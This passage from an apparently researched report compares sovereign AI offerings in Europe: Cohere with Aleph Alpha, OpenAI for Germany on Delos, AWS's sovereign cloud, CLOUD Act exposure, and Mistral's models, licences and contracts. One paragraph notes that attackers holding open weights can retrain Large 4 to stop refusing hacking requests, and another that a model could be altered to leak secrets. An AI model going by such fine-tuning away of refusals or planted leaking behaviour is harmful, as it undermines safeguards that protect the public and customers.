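The first argument is persuasive for customers with isolated networks, who can't use a better model that is available only as an online service. A smaller model can also save money, because a bank doesn't need the most powerful one for every routine question. The second argument is more of an ambition, since customers who choose Command A+ give up some capability in return for control.

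The reply is much weaker against open-weight models such as Qwen, which a bank can run on the same machines with just as much control. Cohere's search tools give it an advantage over these models. Customers' distrust of Chinese models may also help, but probably not enough on its own, given McKinsey's findings on how companies choose suppliers.

### What customers may keep

Command A+ has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run, modify and resell the model without paying Cohere. The licence doesn't expire, so if a bank ends its contract or Cohere goes bankrupt, the bank can keep using the copy it has downloaded and pay another company to maintain it. But Cohere doesn't have to release its next model on the same terms.

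Kolibri has the same licence, but the licence covers only the parameters and configuration files. Kumar notes that Aleph Alpha keeps the rights to its training code and methods. A customer can adapt Kolibri to its own work but can't repeat the original training, which would be too expensive for almost any customer anyway.

Some earlier Aleph Alpha models have much tighter restrictions. The models without a fixed vocabulary, for example, are available under the Open Aleph License, which allows non-commercial research and education. A bank would need a separate agreement to use one in its business.

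| Product | What the customer may do | If the contract ends |
|---|---|---|
| Command A+ | run, modify and resell it | keeps its copy |
| Kolibri | run, modify and resell it | keeps its copy, without the training code |
| Aleph Alpha's vocabulary-free models | use them for research and education | may continue non-commercial use |
| North, Compass, Embed and Rerank | depends on the contract | depends on the contract |

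The last row matters most for the bank. Because Command A+ is free, Cohere has to earn its money from services and the software around the model. It is unclear what Cohere's contracts usually allow after they end, so the bank might then lose North, along with the connections and automated workflows its employees have built.

Each embedding model represents meaning with its own numbers, so if the bank lost Embed, another model couldn't search the lists Embed had created. The bank would have to process all its documents again with a replacement and check that the new search works as well as the old one. Until then, the adviser's question about the mortgage might go unanswered, even though the bank would still have its documents and its language model.

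A careful buyer would therefore negotiate a permanent right to run the last installed versions of all these products, including after a bankruptcy. It would also ask for its workflows and records in a format that other software can read. Without these terms, a bank that owns its hardware and has a free copy of the model can still depend on Cohere for the assistant its employees use every day.

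## How US AI labs and cloud companies compete for the same customers

A ministry or bank that wants to control its AI has US alternatives to Cohere. When Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their deal in April 2026, they promised an "independent, enterprise-grade sovereign alternative" to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Cohere acquires Aleph Alpha to form US AI counterweight* (2026). By then, OpenAI already had German partners to sell its models to public authorities, and Amazon had opened a separate cloud for Europe.

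German officials support these offers too. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister who presented the merger in Berlin, had welcomed Amazon's new cloud three months earlier in a press release from Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026). In the same release, Claudia Plattner, who runs Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, described a "dual strategy" of strengthening European suppliers and adapting foreign products so that Germany can use them securely and independently. Cohere therefore can't expect the German government to keep its American competitors out.

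### OpenAI for Germany

In September 2025, OpenAI and SAP, Germany's largest software company, announced OpenAI for Germany. The service would bring OpenAI's models to "millions of public sector employees" and help them with work such as managing records and analysing administrative data (SAP, 2025). They planned to launch it in 2026.

The models are supposed to run on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that offers German authorities Microsoft's cloud software and Office programs. Delos owns the infrastructure, operates the platform and licenses the products, while Microsoft only supplies technology (Delos Cloud, 2024). The european.cloud directory entry *Delos Cloud* describes the system as physically separate from Microsoft's own cloud, with the BSI monitoring outgoing data.

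Many of the people who run Delos's cloud work for Arvato Systems, an IT company owned by the German media group Bertelsmann. According to BTW Media, they have German security clearance, and Delos planned for more than 60 people at an operations centre near Gütersloh and 80 workplaces at another near Leipzig. Authorities pay 15 percent more than Microsoft's German list price, near the low end of the premium McKinsey's respondents expected for sovereign products. That surcharge applies to Microsoft's services, and there seems to be no public price for OpenAI's models.

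Delos has progressed slowly. It opened the Gütersloh centre in September 2025 and the Leipzig one in January 2026, when its data centres were still in "final preparation". In May 2026 the state theatre in Stuttgart began a pilot with Office 365 and a few other Microsoft services. On an undated product page, SAP still promises that capabilities for the German public sector "will be available soon on Delos Cloud".

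As of early December 2026, neither company seems to have announced that any authority was using OpenAI's models on Delos. It is unclear how many of the 4,000 AI chips SAP planned to install are running. If "millions" of employees means at least two million, each chip would have to serve at least 500 people even with all 4,000 running. A chip may be able to handle occasional questions from that many people, but probably not AI agents that work on a task for hours.

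The design does well on two of the ministry's four questions, because the data stays in Germany and a German company operates the system. It also reduces the risk from foreign courts. But its continued availability depends on Microsoft's software and OpenAI's models, and SAP didn't specify in its announcement which models Delos would get or whether Delos would hold its own copies.

### The AWS European Sovereign Cloud

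Amazon has kept ownership of the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026 with data centres in Brandenburg, the German state around Berlin. It owns the service through a new parent company with three German subsidiaries. EU citizens manage these companies, and a five-member advisory board, which includes three Amazon employees, oversees sovereignty.

An AWS representative said in Constellation Research's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud available with EU AWS Local Zones on deck* that the cloud's operating staff must live in the EU and can do their jobs only while physically there. An American living in Potsdam could qualify, since the rule concerns residence rather than citizenship. AWS promises that the cloud doesn't critically depend on anything outside the EU and that even metadata, such as user roles and billing records, can stay in the EU.

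AWS's sovereign cloud offers Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives customers access to models from Amazon and other developers. The choice of models was limited at first. According to Fröhlich and Söldner's *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, AWS announced in May 2026 that it would add Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI in the coming months. The list included no Anthropic models and none of OpenAI's closed models, so the cloud would not have suited a customer who wanted the best American AI. It is unclear which of the new models were available by December.

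AWS named an energy company, a university hospital and an educational publisher as customers that had "already chosen" the cloud. Their own statements were more cautious, and the hospital and the publisher both said they were "looking forward to exploring" what it could do for them. Partners were further along. By May, the cloud's marketplace had over 165 products, and SAP was selling business software there.

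| | OpenAI for Germany | AWS European Sovereign Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | SAP, through Delos Cloud | Amazon, through German companies |
| Staff | Delos Cloud and Arvato Systems | AWS employees living in the EU |
| Cloud software | Microsoft's | Amazon's |
| Models | OpenAI's, not specified | Amazon's and some open-weight models |
| Where data stays | Germany | EU |
| Status in late 2026 | no known launch; pilots of Microsoft services | open since January |

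Amazon's offer is much further along but offers less jurisdictional control. In France, Microsoft and Google have chosen something closer to the Delos model, in which local companies run their technology. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's technology, and the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's. A ministry choosing between these arrangements has to consider how far an American court order can reach.

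### What the CLOUD Act allows

The CLOUD Act of 2018 came out of a dispute about emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that an American search warrant didn't cover them, and Congress changed the law while the Supreme Court was considering the case. Under the Act, a provider of communications or computing services must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it stores that data abroad.

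If American prosecutors suspected a manufacturer of bribing German officials and wanted to read the conversations a ministry's staff had with an AI assistant, they would need a search warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause that the conversations contain evidence of a crime. They could get basic account details, such as names and payment records, with a subpoena. The Act doesn't let them browse the ministry's files at will, though American intelligence agencies have separate surveillance powers with looser rules.

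The prosecutors then serve the warrant on the company that provides the assistant. US courts can also have authority over a foreign company if it does enough business in the United States. The warrant covers data that the company can obtain, which may include data at a subsidiary, and the court can forbid the company from warning the ministry.

The Act gives the company 14 days to challenge the order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance could break the law of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States under the Act. By the end of 2025, only Britain and Australia had such agreements in force, so the company could not use this route to protect a German ministry's data. It can still argue that the court should respect a conflicting foreign law, and the judge then weighs the interests of both countries.

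Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, creates such a conflict. Under it, a foreign court order isn't by itself a valid reason to transfer personal data. The order normally has to rest on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A provider that loses its case in the US might therefore have to break either US or EU law.

#### Encryption

The Act doesn't require providers to decrypt data. If the ministry encrypts its archive and keeps the keys on its own premises, a cloud company can hand over only unreadable files. Many sovereign products rely on this, and it works well for storage.

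Encryption works less well for AI because the server has to decrypt each question and document before the model can process them. For a short time, the readable text is in the memory of a machine that someone else operates. AWS tries to address this with hardware and software that keep its own employees out. Its new system for running models, Mantle, should prevent operators from seeing a customer's questions or the answers, according to Fröhlich and Söldner. This protects against a curious administrator and would also make a warrant harder to carry out. But Amazon designs and updates the system, so customers have to trust that nobody will force Amazon to build a way in.

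Deleting data can protect customers as much as encrypting it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promoted a binding "zero data retention" option to German companies, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their content for later analysis, according to Ernicke in *Deutschland-Ausbau*. OpenAI can't hand over conversations under a warrant if it hasn't stored any. In 2025, when a New York court made OpenAI preserve users' chats for a copyright case, OpenAI said the order didn't affect business customers with this option. An authority that uses the option and must keep records of its decisions would have to store them itself.

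#### Local ownership

The Decoder's *SAP and OpenAI plan to launch an AI platform* objected that OpenAI for Germany runs on Microsoft's technology and that American authorities can access data held by American companies. The objection is weaker than it looks because Delos, not Microsoft, would hold the data. If Microsoft really has no remote access, it would have no data to hand over in response to a warrant.

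SAP is a more promising target for the prosecutors. Its shares trade in New York and it has a large American business, so American courts can probably give it orders. The prosecutors could then argue that SAP controls the data its subsidiary Delos stores. SAP would have good counterarguments, including German secrecy law and the fact that Delos serves only German authorities. German ownership doesn't rule out a dispute, but it moves the dispute to a company with stronger reasons to resist and better arguments for doing so.

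Amazon's position is harder to defend because the American parent owns the German companies. The owner of a German limited company can normally give its managers binding instructions and dismiss them. AWS emphasises that the managers are EU citizens who must obey European law. They must refuse an illegal instruction, and the GDPR would often give them grounds to refuse a transfer of data. Stopping a transfer might therefore depend on a few managers in Germany defying Amazon, while an American judge considered fining Amazon for their refusal. No court seems to have decided such a case.

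#### The testimony in Paris

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to the US authorities without the French authorities' consent. He said he couldn't, but added that it had never happened. He said Microsoft examines each request, contests those it considers unfounded and tries to redirect the authorities to the customer.

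Opponents of American clouds have quoted the first half of his answer ever since. It described the law honestly, and a lawyer for any company with a large American business would have to give a similar answer. Amazon responded to the wider debate by saying that since 2020, when it began publishing the number of such disclosures, it had not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States.

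These replies suggest that the risk is small for most customers. American prosecutors rarely need a German hospital's files, and Justice Department guidance tells them to request data from a business itself, rather than its cloud provider, when they can. But a good record offers little reassurance to a defence ministry, because the US government would be most interested in its files during a kind of dispute that hasn't happened yet.

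### When a supplier cuts off access

Protecting data from court orders does not keep a service running. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft replied that it had never suspended its services to the court itself. Either way, European governments saw that an American decision could affect an office in the Netherlands.

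The June 2026 order against foreign use of two Anthropic models affected many more people, because the company cut off all customers. Gomez told Nolan that the episode had "woken everyone up" and that "renting AI from someone rather than owning it is a national security risk". He thinks countries need to control the data centres and chips as well as the models.

The facts support the first part of his argument better than the second. American customers lost access too, so depending on a single hosted model was dangerous even for customers the order didn't target. A bank with a second supplier could have switched to it without owning a data centre. The order also concerned two very advanced models, so it is weak evidence of how Washington would treat an ordinary writing assistant.

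Delos and Microsoft have tried to prepare for sanctions. Delos Cloud (2025) announced an agreement with Microsoft to keep services running if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe. It also announced an alliance with Bleu for technical and operational help in a crisis. Microsoft had already promised in April 2025 to fight any order to suspend its European operations, and to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use. According to european.cloud, Delos can keep working without updates.

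The published part of the agreement doesn't mention OpenAI, though. If Delos has its own copies of OpenAI's models, it could probably still run them after a ban, at least technically. But if OpenAI controls the copies or the keys needed to use them, officials could lose the assistant and still have email. An authority should find out which is the case before it signs a contract.

AWS lets authorised European employees use a replica of the source code in exceptional cases, and says its cloud could run indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world. These measures offer strong protection if the connection is lost. A legal ban would be harder to withstand, because US export rules can apply to American software abroad, and Amazon might be punished for its subsidiary's actions. Customers who use open-weight models on Bedrock are less exposed to a ban than those who use Amazon's own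 models, because they can download the same models and run them on another cloud, such as Schwarz Group's STACKIT.

#### The cost of a weaker model

Guarding against a cut-off has a price if it means using a less capable model every day. Imagine that the best American assistant saves an official 40 minutes per working day and a sovereign one saves 30. Over 220 working days, the sovereign assistant saves 6,600 minutes. If the American one is unavailable for *D* days, it saves:

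40 × (220 − *D*) minutes

The two are equal when *D* is 55. The official would be better off with the sovereign assistant only if the American one were out of service for more than a quarter of every working year. If a cut-off of that length happened only once in ten years, the official would be much better off with the American assistant, which has the better model.

The numbers are invented, and they suit office work better than a hospital or an army, where a day without the system might do more harm than years of slightly slower work. They also leave out the disclosure of secrets, which nobody can undo. But for ordinary tasks, Gomez's argument holds only if the gap in capability is small or the risk of interruption is high.

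A ministry can also avoid the choice by using the American model and keeping a sovereign one installed as a backup. In the example, it would save 40 minutes on normal days and 30 during a cut-off, so it would never do worse than with the sovereign model alone. But it would have to pay for two systems and test the backup regularly. This may well be sensible for many authorities. It is less attractive for Cohere, because customers probably won't pay as much for a backup as for an assistant they use every day.

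### The advantage of scale

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Cohere's annual recurring revenue in September was probably about $398 million, so OpenAI's revenue is roughly 125 times as large. Spending $1 billion to develop a model would cost OpenAI 2 percent of a year's revenue and Cohere about two and a half years' revenue.

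Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion by 2040 in its sovereign cloud, a small project by Amazon's standards. Spread over 15 years, that is €520 million a year (about $620 million), or one and a half times Cohere's yearly subscription income. The money pays for a single regional cloud, which can reuse software Amazon has already developed for the rest of the world.

The difference in computing power is similar. Ernicke reports that OpenAI discussed a German data centre of up to one gigawatt, costing at least €10 billion, with Chancellor Friedrich Merz and other ministers. The talks produced no concrete result, but they give an idea of the size of site OpenAI considers reasonable. If each AI chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, one gigawatt could power 500,000 chips, while Aleph Alpha trained Kolibri on 768. Cohere promised to commit C$1.7 billion (about €1 billion)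 to computing in Canada, which is at most a tenth of the cost of the German site.

Large companies can charge less because they spread the cost of each model over many more customers. They can also sell at a loss for longer. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web. Customers benefit from this for now, but the low prices may not last.

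Distribution may matter more than price. A German authority that moves its Office programs to Delos could add an AI assistant under its existing contract, and its staff would already know the software. A company that uses Amazon's cloud can open an account in the sovereign version and keep most of its tools. Cohere has to persuade the same customers to make a separate purchase, and sometimes to buy their own chips.

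SAP shows how hard it is to secure partners against these rivals. Constellation Research says it was an Aleph Alpha customer, but it also offers OpenAI's models through Delos and its own software through AWS. Thomas Hutton of the research firm Forrester told ITPro that the merged company's success depends on its leaders staying united while competing with the "massive budgets" of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Cohere probably also needs to avoid competing on price. It has a better chance with customers who can't use a hosted American model, or who want engineers to adapt a system to their own work.

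### How independent Cohere is

Hutton also described the merger as a way for governments and regulated industries to avoid relying on "US cloud laws". Cohere itself has many American ties, so it should face the same questions as Delos and Amazon.

Nvidia owns shares in Cohere, but nothing public suggests that it controls the company, and a shareholder can't read customers' files. Dependence on Nvidia's chips is a more serious problem. If the United States banned further exports, the chips a bank had already bought would keep working, but the bank might be unable to replace them or add more, and Cohere would struggle to train its next model. SAP, Aleph Alpha and almost every other sovereign supplier in Europe have the same problem.

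The United States has even considered controlling models that foreigners train on American chips. A rule from January 2025 would have restricted exports of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, including some trained abroad. The government announced in May that it was withdrawing it. Developers usually estimate the computing needed for training like this:

calculations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

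Command A+ uses 25 billion parameters per token, so it would have crossed the limit only if Cohere had trained it on about 670 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use. The rule also exempted open-weight models. It would not have affected Cohere's current customers, but a similar rule might cover a future closed frontier model.

Cohere also sells its models through American clouds, including Amazon's and Microsoft's. Customers who use them there have much the same legal exposure as any other customer of those clouds, because a warrant can go to the cloud's owner even though Cohere is Canadian. The same is true of a private deployment in an isolated area of an American cloud, which Cohere's *Sovereign AI in Germany* advertises as one option.

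Cohere chose CoreWeave, an American company, to provide its government-subsidised data centre in Canada. Gomez told Nolan that "domestically controlled infrastructure is the first piece of the puzzle", but a CoreWeave site in Ontario is domestic only in its location. If CoreWeave had to stop serving Cohere, training would be interrupted and the next version of Cohere's models would be late, though customers who run the models elsewhere could keep using their current version.

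Cohere has offices in San Francisco and New York and earned more than half its revenue from American customers in late 2025. A group of publishers, including Condé Nast and the Toronto Star, sued it for copyright infringement in New York in February 2025. Because of these ties, US prosecutors could serve a CLOUD Act warrant on Cohere for data it holds, such as conversations stored in Model Vault, its managed service. Its American employees might also have to stop working for a customer under US sanctions.

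| American involvement | Cohere's models in a US cloud | Cohere's models on the customer's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia as shareholder | no access to files | no access to files |
| Nvidia's chips | the cloud company supplies them | existing chips work, new ones may be unavailable |
| US cloud company | may have to hand over data or end the service | not involved |
| US-owned training site | new models may be late | new models may be late |
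| Cohere's US offices | exposes data that Cohere holds | exposes only what the customer sends to Cohere |

Running Cohere's software on the customer's own machines protects confidential data well, but technical support can weaken that protection. A bank's technicians may send Cohere an error report that contains part of a confidential document. If an engineer in New York opens it, the text has left the bank and its country. A careful customer would remove confidential text before sending the report, or require Cohere's staff to work on site.

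A German ministry could get the same protection by running one of OpenAI's open-weight models on its own servers. Cohere's independence matters more later, when the ministry needs repairs or a newer model. An export ban aimed at American companies could stop OpenAI from providing either, but it wouldn't automatically apply to Cohere, which is Canadian. Cohere could then keep sending engineers and new models as long as the Canadian government didn't object and the company had enough chips to train the models.

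## Mistral as the main European rival

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. A German ministry is more likely to compare Cohere with Mistral than with any other European developer. Investors value the two companies about equally, and both train their own models and install them on customers' machines. But Mistral is French, so the ministry would have a supplier under EU law and wouldn't need to worry about Canadian courts.

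### Owners and revenue

Samsung led Mistral's €3 billion round in September 2026. According to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, the co-leads were the investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund. The European Commission invests in that fund (KIberblick, *Mistral*, 2026). Luxembourg also bought shares, and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, added to its earlier investment. In November, Deutsche Telekom announced that it had put €100 million into the same round (Faisal, *Deutsche Telekom Puts €100 Million Into Mistral*, 2026).

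ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, became Mistral's main shareholder a year earlier. It paid €1.3 billion for about 11 percent, according to Reuters' *Europe’s most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor* (2025). The new shares issued in 2026 would have reduced that stake to about 9.4 percent if ASML hadn't bought some of them. Samsung hasn't said how much it invested, but it would have needed to supply about two thirds of the €3 billion to overtake ASML.

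Both companies want to use Mistral's technology as well as own a stake in the company. Samsung plans to use it to improve its chip manufacturing, according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026). Such shareholders bring difficult industrial problems and the money to pay for solutions. But their orders are weaker evidence of demand than orders from customers with no stake in Mistral, and a rival chipmaker may hesitate to share production data with a company that Samsung partly owns.

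Mistral's post-money valuation rose from €11.7 billion to just over €21 billion in a year, which many reports described as almost doubling. Excluding the new investment, the company was valued at €18 billion, 54 percent above the earlier €11.7 billion.

Mensch said that Mistral was on track for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue (ARR) by the end of 2026 and that he expected to beat that figure. At the exchange rate AFP used for the round, Mistral's €18 billion valuation is $21 billion, or 21 times the expected ARR. Cohere's ratio in its October round was about 52, but a fairer comparison uses year-end ARR for both companies. If Cohere's ARR kept growing 18 percent a quarter, it would reach about $470 million by the end of the year, for a ratio of 44. On that basis, Cohere's investors paid roughly twice as much as Mistral's for each dollar of ARR.

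Mistral's figure is a forecast by its chief executive, and it's unclear whether it includes data-centre rent, which usually has a lower profit margin than software. Investors may also have paid more for Cohere because several of them do business with it. Still, $1 billion would be a lot of revenue for a company that many people had dismissed that summer.

### A large model in the middle of the field

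Mistral released a preview of its largest model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and the trained parameters on 29 October. Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.05 trillion parameters, almost five times as many as Cohere's Command A+. It uses 49 billion of them for each token, or 52 billion including the input and output layers. Maier (2026) reports in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that the model can handle a million tokens at once and that its training data covered more than 160 languages, including all the official languages of the EU.

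Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called Large 4 "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding" (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The coding claim has some support. Large 4 scored 41 percent on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 40 percent for GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. It also used 47 percent fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3 on a broader coding index. Mistral's lead was likely to last about a week, because another Chinese developer, Moonshot, planned to release an open model by 4 November that scored 67 percent on Terminal-Bench.

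The claim about cybersecurity is weaker. On a combined index of finding and repairing software flaws, Mistral reports scores of 51 percent for its own model and 56 and 57 percent for two Chinese open models.

Large 4 is further behind on a broader measure, version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where it scored 26, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each scored 32, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Cohere's Command A+ scored 37 in May, but probably on an earlier version of the index. On version 5, that score would put it ahead of the best Chinese open models of the following autumn, which is implausible.

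Large 4 is therefore well behind the best closed models, and customers would choose it for other reasons. Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask most for "business continuity". The American order in June strengthened that concern by keeping Anthropic's two newest models offline for nearly three weeks.

### What the open models cost

According to KIberblick, the licence for Large 4 lets anyone use, change, retrain and share the model, even commercially, with one exception. A company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use if its customers largely control the inputs, settings or training data.

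A ministry can run Large 4 for its own staff without paying Mistral, but a cloud company such as STACKIT would have to negotiate with Mistral before offering it to the same ministry. Many public IT agencies host software for dozens of other authorities. If those authorities count as third parties, the agency might need Mistral's permission. The licence doesn't specify how much control over the inputs would make permission necessary, so an agency should ask Mistral first.

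Cohere's Apache 2.0 licence has no such restriction, although Mistral has the stronger reputation for openness. Mistral's previous large model also had an Apache licence, according to TestingCatalog's *Mistral AI released Mistral 3 Large and Ministral 3 under Apache 2.0*. Mistral has been trying different ways to give models away without losing its largest customers. Its 2025 *Modified MIT License* excluded any company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, so a large bank couldn't use the model even internally. The newer licence lets such a bank use the model but excludes competing hosts.

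This matters if Mistral goes bankrupt or raises its prices. The ministry would keep its copy, but another cloud company couldn't simply offer the same model as a service, the way it could with Command A+.

Running Large 4 also takes much more hardware than running Command A+. At 4 bits per parameter, Large 4 needs about 525 GB of memory. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this version runs on four Nvidia B200 chips. Command A+ needs one B200. The standard version of Large 4 requires eight of the newer B300 chips.

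Few customers would save money by buying them. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for its online service. Suppose a bank's staff ask a million questions a month, each with 9,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output:

9,000 × $0.70 + 1,000 × $2.10 = $8,400 a month

In the earlier example of a bank buying its own hardware, the server cost €20,000 a month before electricity, and Large 4 would probably need a more expensive one. Mistral also cut the list price almost by half in the three weeks after the preview. A bank would run this model itself for control, because the savings alone wouldn't justify it.

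Open weights also pose a risk to public safety. Mistral found that Large 4 could make cyberattacks easier, and it plans to improve the safeguards over the following months. It can update its own online service, but not the copies that others have downloaded. In Mistral's own tests, the model refused 96.6 percent of malicious requests about hacking, but a skilled attacker who has the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing.

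In August Mistral announced that it would also sell access to GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model. Mensch defended this as giving customers a choice while protecting their data with "regional controls". Two months later, Stock questioned whether companies could trust Chinese open models and warned that someone could alter a model's behaviour to leak secrets. The two positions are compatible if Mistral's own hosting prevents such leaks, but they make it harder to argue that customers should avoid Chinese models on principle.

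Mistral also has a chatbot for the general public, Le Chat, whereas Cohere concentrates on organisations. Running Le Chat takes computing power, and many users pay nothing. In return, Mistral gets feedback and a name that officials may already know when their ministry chooses an assistant, though Le Chat doesn't give the ministry any more control over that assistant.

### Its own data centres

Cohere rents its computing power, while Mistral has built part of its own. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its European data centres, five times as many as Aleph Alpha used for Kolibri. Stock put the power of the French cluster at 10 megawatts, about a hundredth of that of the German site that OpenAI discussed with ministers.

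If each chip costs €50,000 with its share of servers, cables and buildings (the real price isn't public), the 3,800 chips cost €190 million. The €3 billion round could then pay for almost 16 such clusters if Mistral spent it on nothing else. Mensch expects the money to give Mistral about as much computing power as the Chinese developers have. That may be enough to catch up with them, but judging by the index scores, the Chinese developers also seem to get better performance from each chip.

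A customer of Mistral's cloud gets both the model and the machines from one European company. This makes jurisdiction simpler, because no American cloud company is involved. But a financial failure at Mistral would endanger both the model's development and the data centre. A customer can avoid relying on Mistral for both by running the model on its own chips or with another host that has a licence.

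Mistral also needs customers to use its computing capacity. In July 2026 it agreed to supply Microsoft with capacity in Europe in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft et Mistral renforcent leur partenariat dans l'IA*. The revenue can help pay for data centres that European customers also use. But it makes Mistral, which sells independence from American technology, rely on an American customer, and Mistral can't use the chips Microsoft rents to train its next model.

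Mistral calls itself the only AI company in the world that builds the "full stack" of open models, infrastructure and products. Google also has all three, including open-weight models and its own chips. The claim would be much more accurate if it covered only European companies.

### The French armed forces

Mistral's best-documented government contract is with the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. According to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, the ministry awarded the company a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025. All the armed services can use Mistral's models, software and support. Several public bodies can too, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the aerospace research office ONERA (The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026)). AMIAD, the ministry's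 AI agency, oversees the agreement.

The ministry didn't disclose the agreement's value. Framework agreements usually set prices and conditions, and each unit then places its own orders, so even a published maximum might be a poor guide to Mistral's income. France allocated €130 million to defence AI in 2024 and planned to double that by the end of its military spending plan. As a rough illustration, if Mistral received a tenth of the 2024 figure each year, it would earn €13 million, about 1.5 percent of the ARR it expects. The agreement probably benefits Mistral more through prestige than through revenue.

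The ministry gets a good deal of control, though it still depends on American chips. It can run the software on its own premises, it is subject to the same courts as its supplier, and it has a classified supercomputer, Asgard, for work that can't leave a secure network.

Army Recognition expected the first uses to be paperwork, such as translating manuals, summarising reports and searching maintenance records. Thierry (2026) reports in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* that by October 2026 the armed forces were using Mistral's technology to draft arms contracts and plan naval missions, and that a robotics unit called Pendragon was also using it. This is a wider range of work than Aleph Alpha's assistant ever did in Baden-Württemberg, but there seem to be no published figures on time saved, number of users or error rates.

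Mistral also does research with AMIAD on robotics and embedded systems, which is software built into equipment such as vehicles (Mistral, 2026). This makes the ministry a development partner as well as a buyer, and a competitor would struggle to replace Mistral when the agreement ends.

In June 2026 the civilian government went further, barring officials from using ChatGPT and similar tools and telling them to use a French model (Imperatrice, *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, 2026). Mistral can also reach public customers through Numspot, a French cloud company whose founders include Bouygues Telecom and Dassault Systèmes. LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026) describes Numspot's planned service, which would run Mistral's models on infrastructure that meets the state's SecNumCloud rules.

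### Germany has been harder

The German federal government, Mistral and SAP signed a letter of intent in November 2025 to explore working together more closely, and a framework agreement was supposed to follow. In October 2026, Gerke reported in *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* that Germany had withdrawn from the project. The digital ministry denied this and said the cooperation was continuing unchanged, according to heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar* (2026).

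The government's answer to a parliamentary question on 3 December shows why both accounts could seem right. The government had never signed a binding framework agreement with the two companies, only the letter of intent (Bundestag's *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026)). It therefore had no contract to withdraw from, and the cooperation had not produced one after a year. The letter had no known value, and it would be wrong to count it as a sale.

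Mistral has done better with German industry. BMW and Siemens Energy were already customers when it opened an office in Munich in September 2026. IT Finanzmagazin's *Mistral eröffnet Hub in München* (2026) puts the local staff at about 30, far fewer than Aleph Alpha had even after its job cuts. The office focuses on industrial AI and "physics AI" models, which predict how physical systems behave. Mistral says in *Hallo, Deutschland!* (2026) that its engineers there will work directly with business customers. The value of the BMW and Siemens Energy contracts isn't public.

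Mistral also used the opening to seek business from banks. It had no new product for them, but it promised AI that could not be shut off from overseas, which is almost the same promise Cohere makes.

### The two companies compared

| | Cohere | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation before new money | $20.5 billion, October 2026 | about $21 billion, September 2026 |
| Latest round | up to $5 billion, still open in October 2026 | €3 billion ($3.5 billion), September 2026 |
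| Raised before that | about $1.6 billion by the end of 2025 | more than €2 billion by the end of 2025 |
| ARR | about $398 million, September 2026 (derived) | $1 billion expected by the end of 2026 |
| Customers (not comparable) | 300, October 2026 | more than 125 large companies, September 2026 |
| Staff | more than 1,000 with Aleph Alpha, September 2026 | unclear |
| Chips used for the newest large model | undisclosed | 3,800, in its own data centres, October 2026 |
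| Known large investors | Schwarz Group, Canada | ASML, Samsung |
| Licence of the newest large model | Apache 2.0, May 2026 | free except for companies that sell model hosting, October 2026 |
| Home government's support | investment of up to C$1.6 billion, October 2026 | three-year defence agreement, December 2025, value undisclosed |

Mistral and Cohere define customers differently, and neither publishes a full list. Mistral counts large companies that use its AI for essential work, while Cohere doesn't explain whom it includes. Dividing each company's revenue by its customer count would therefore be a misleading way to compare contract sizes.

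As the last row shows, Canada supports Cohere mainly as an investor. France has invested in Mistral through Bpifrance, but its armed forces and civil service are also customers, and their daily use can improve the product.

### Other developers outside the United States and China

Riehl called Cohere and Mistral the only leading AI labs outside the United States and China. This is roughly right if it refers to independent companies that train large general-purpose models and sell them to businesses in many countries, but it is much less reliable as a judgement about technical ability.

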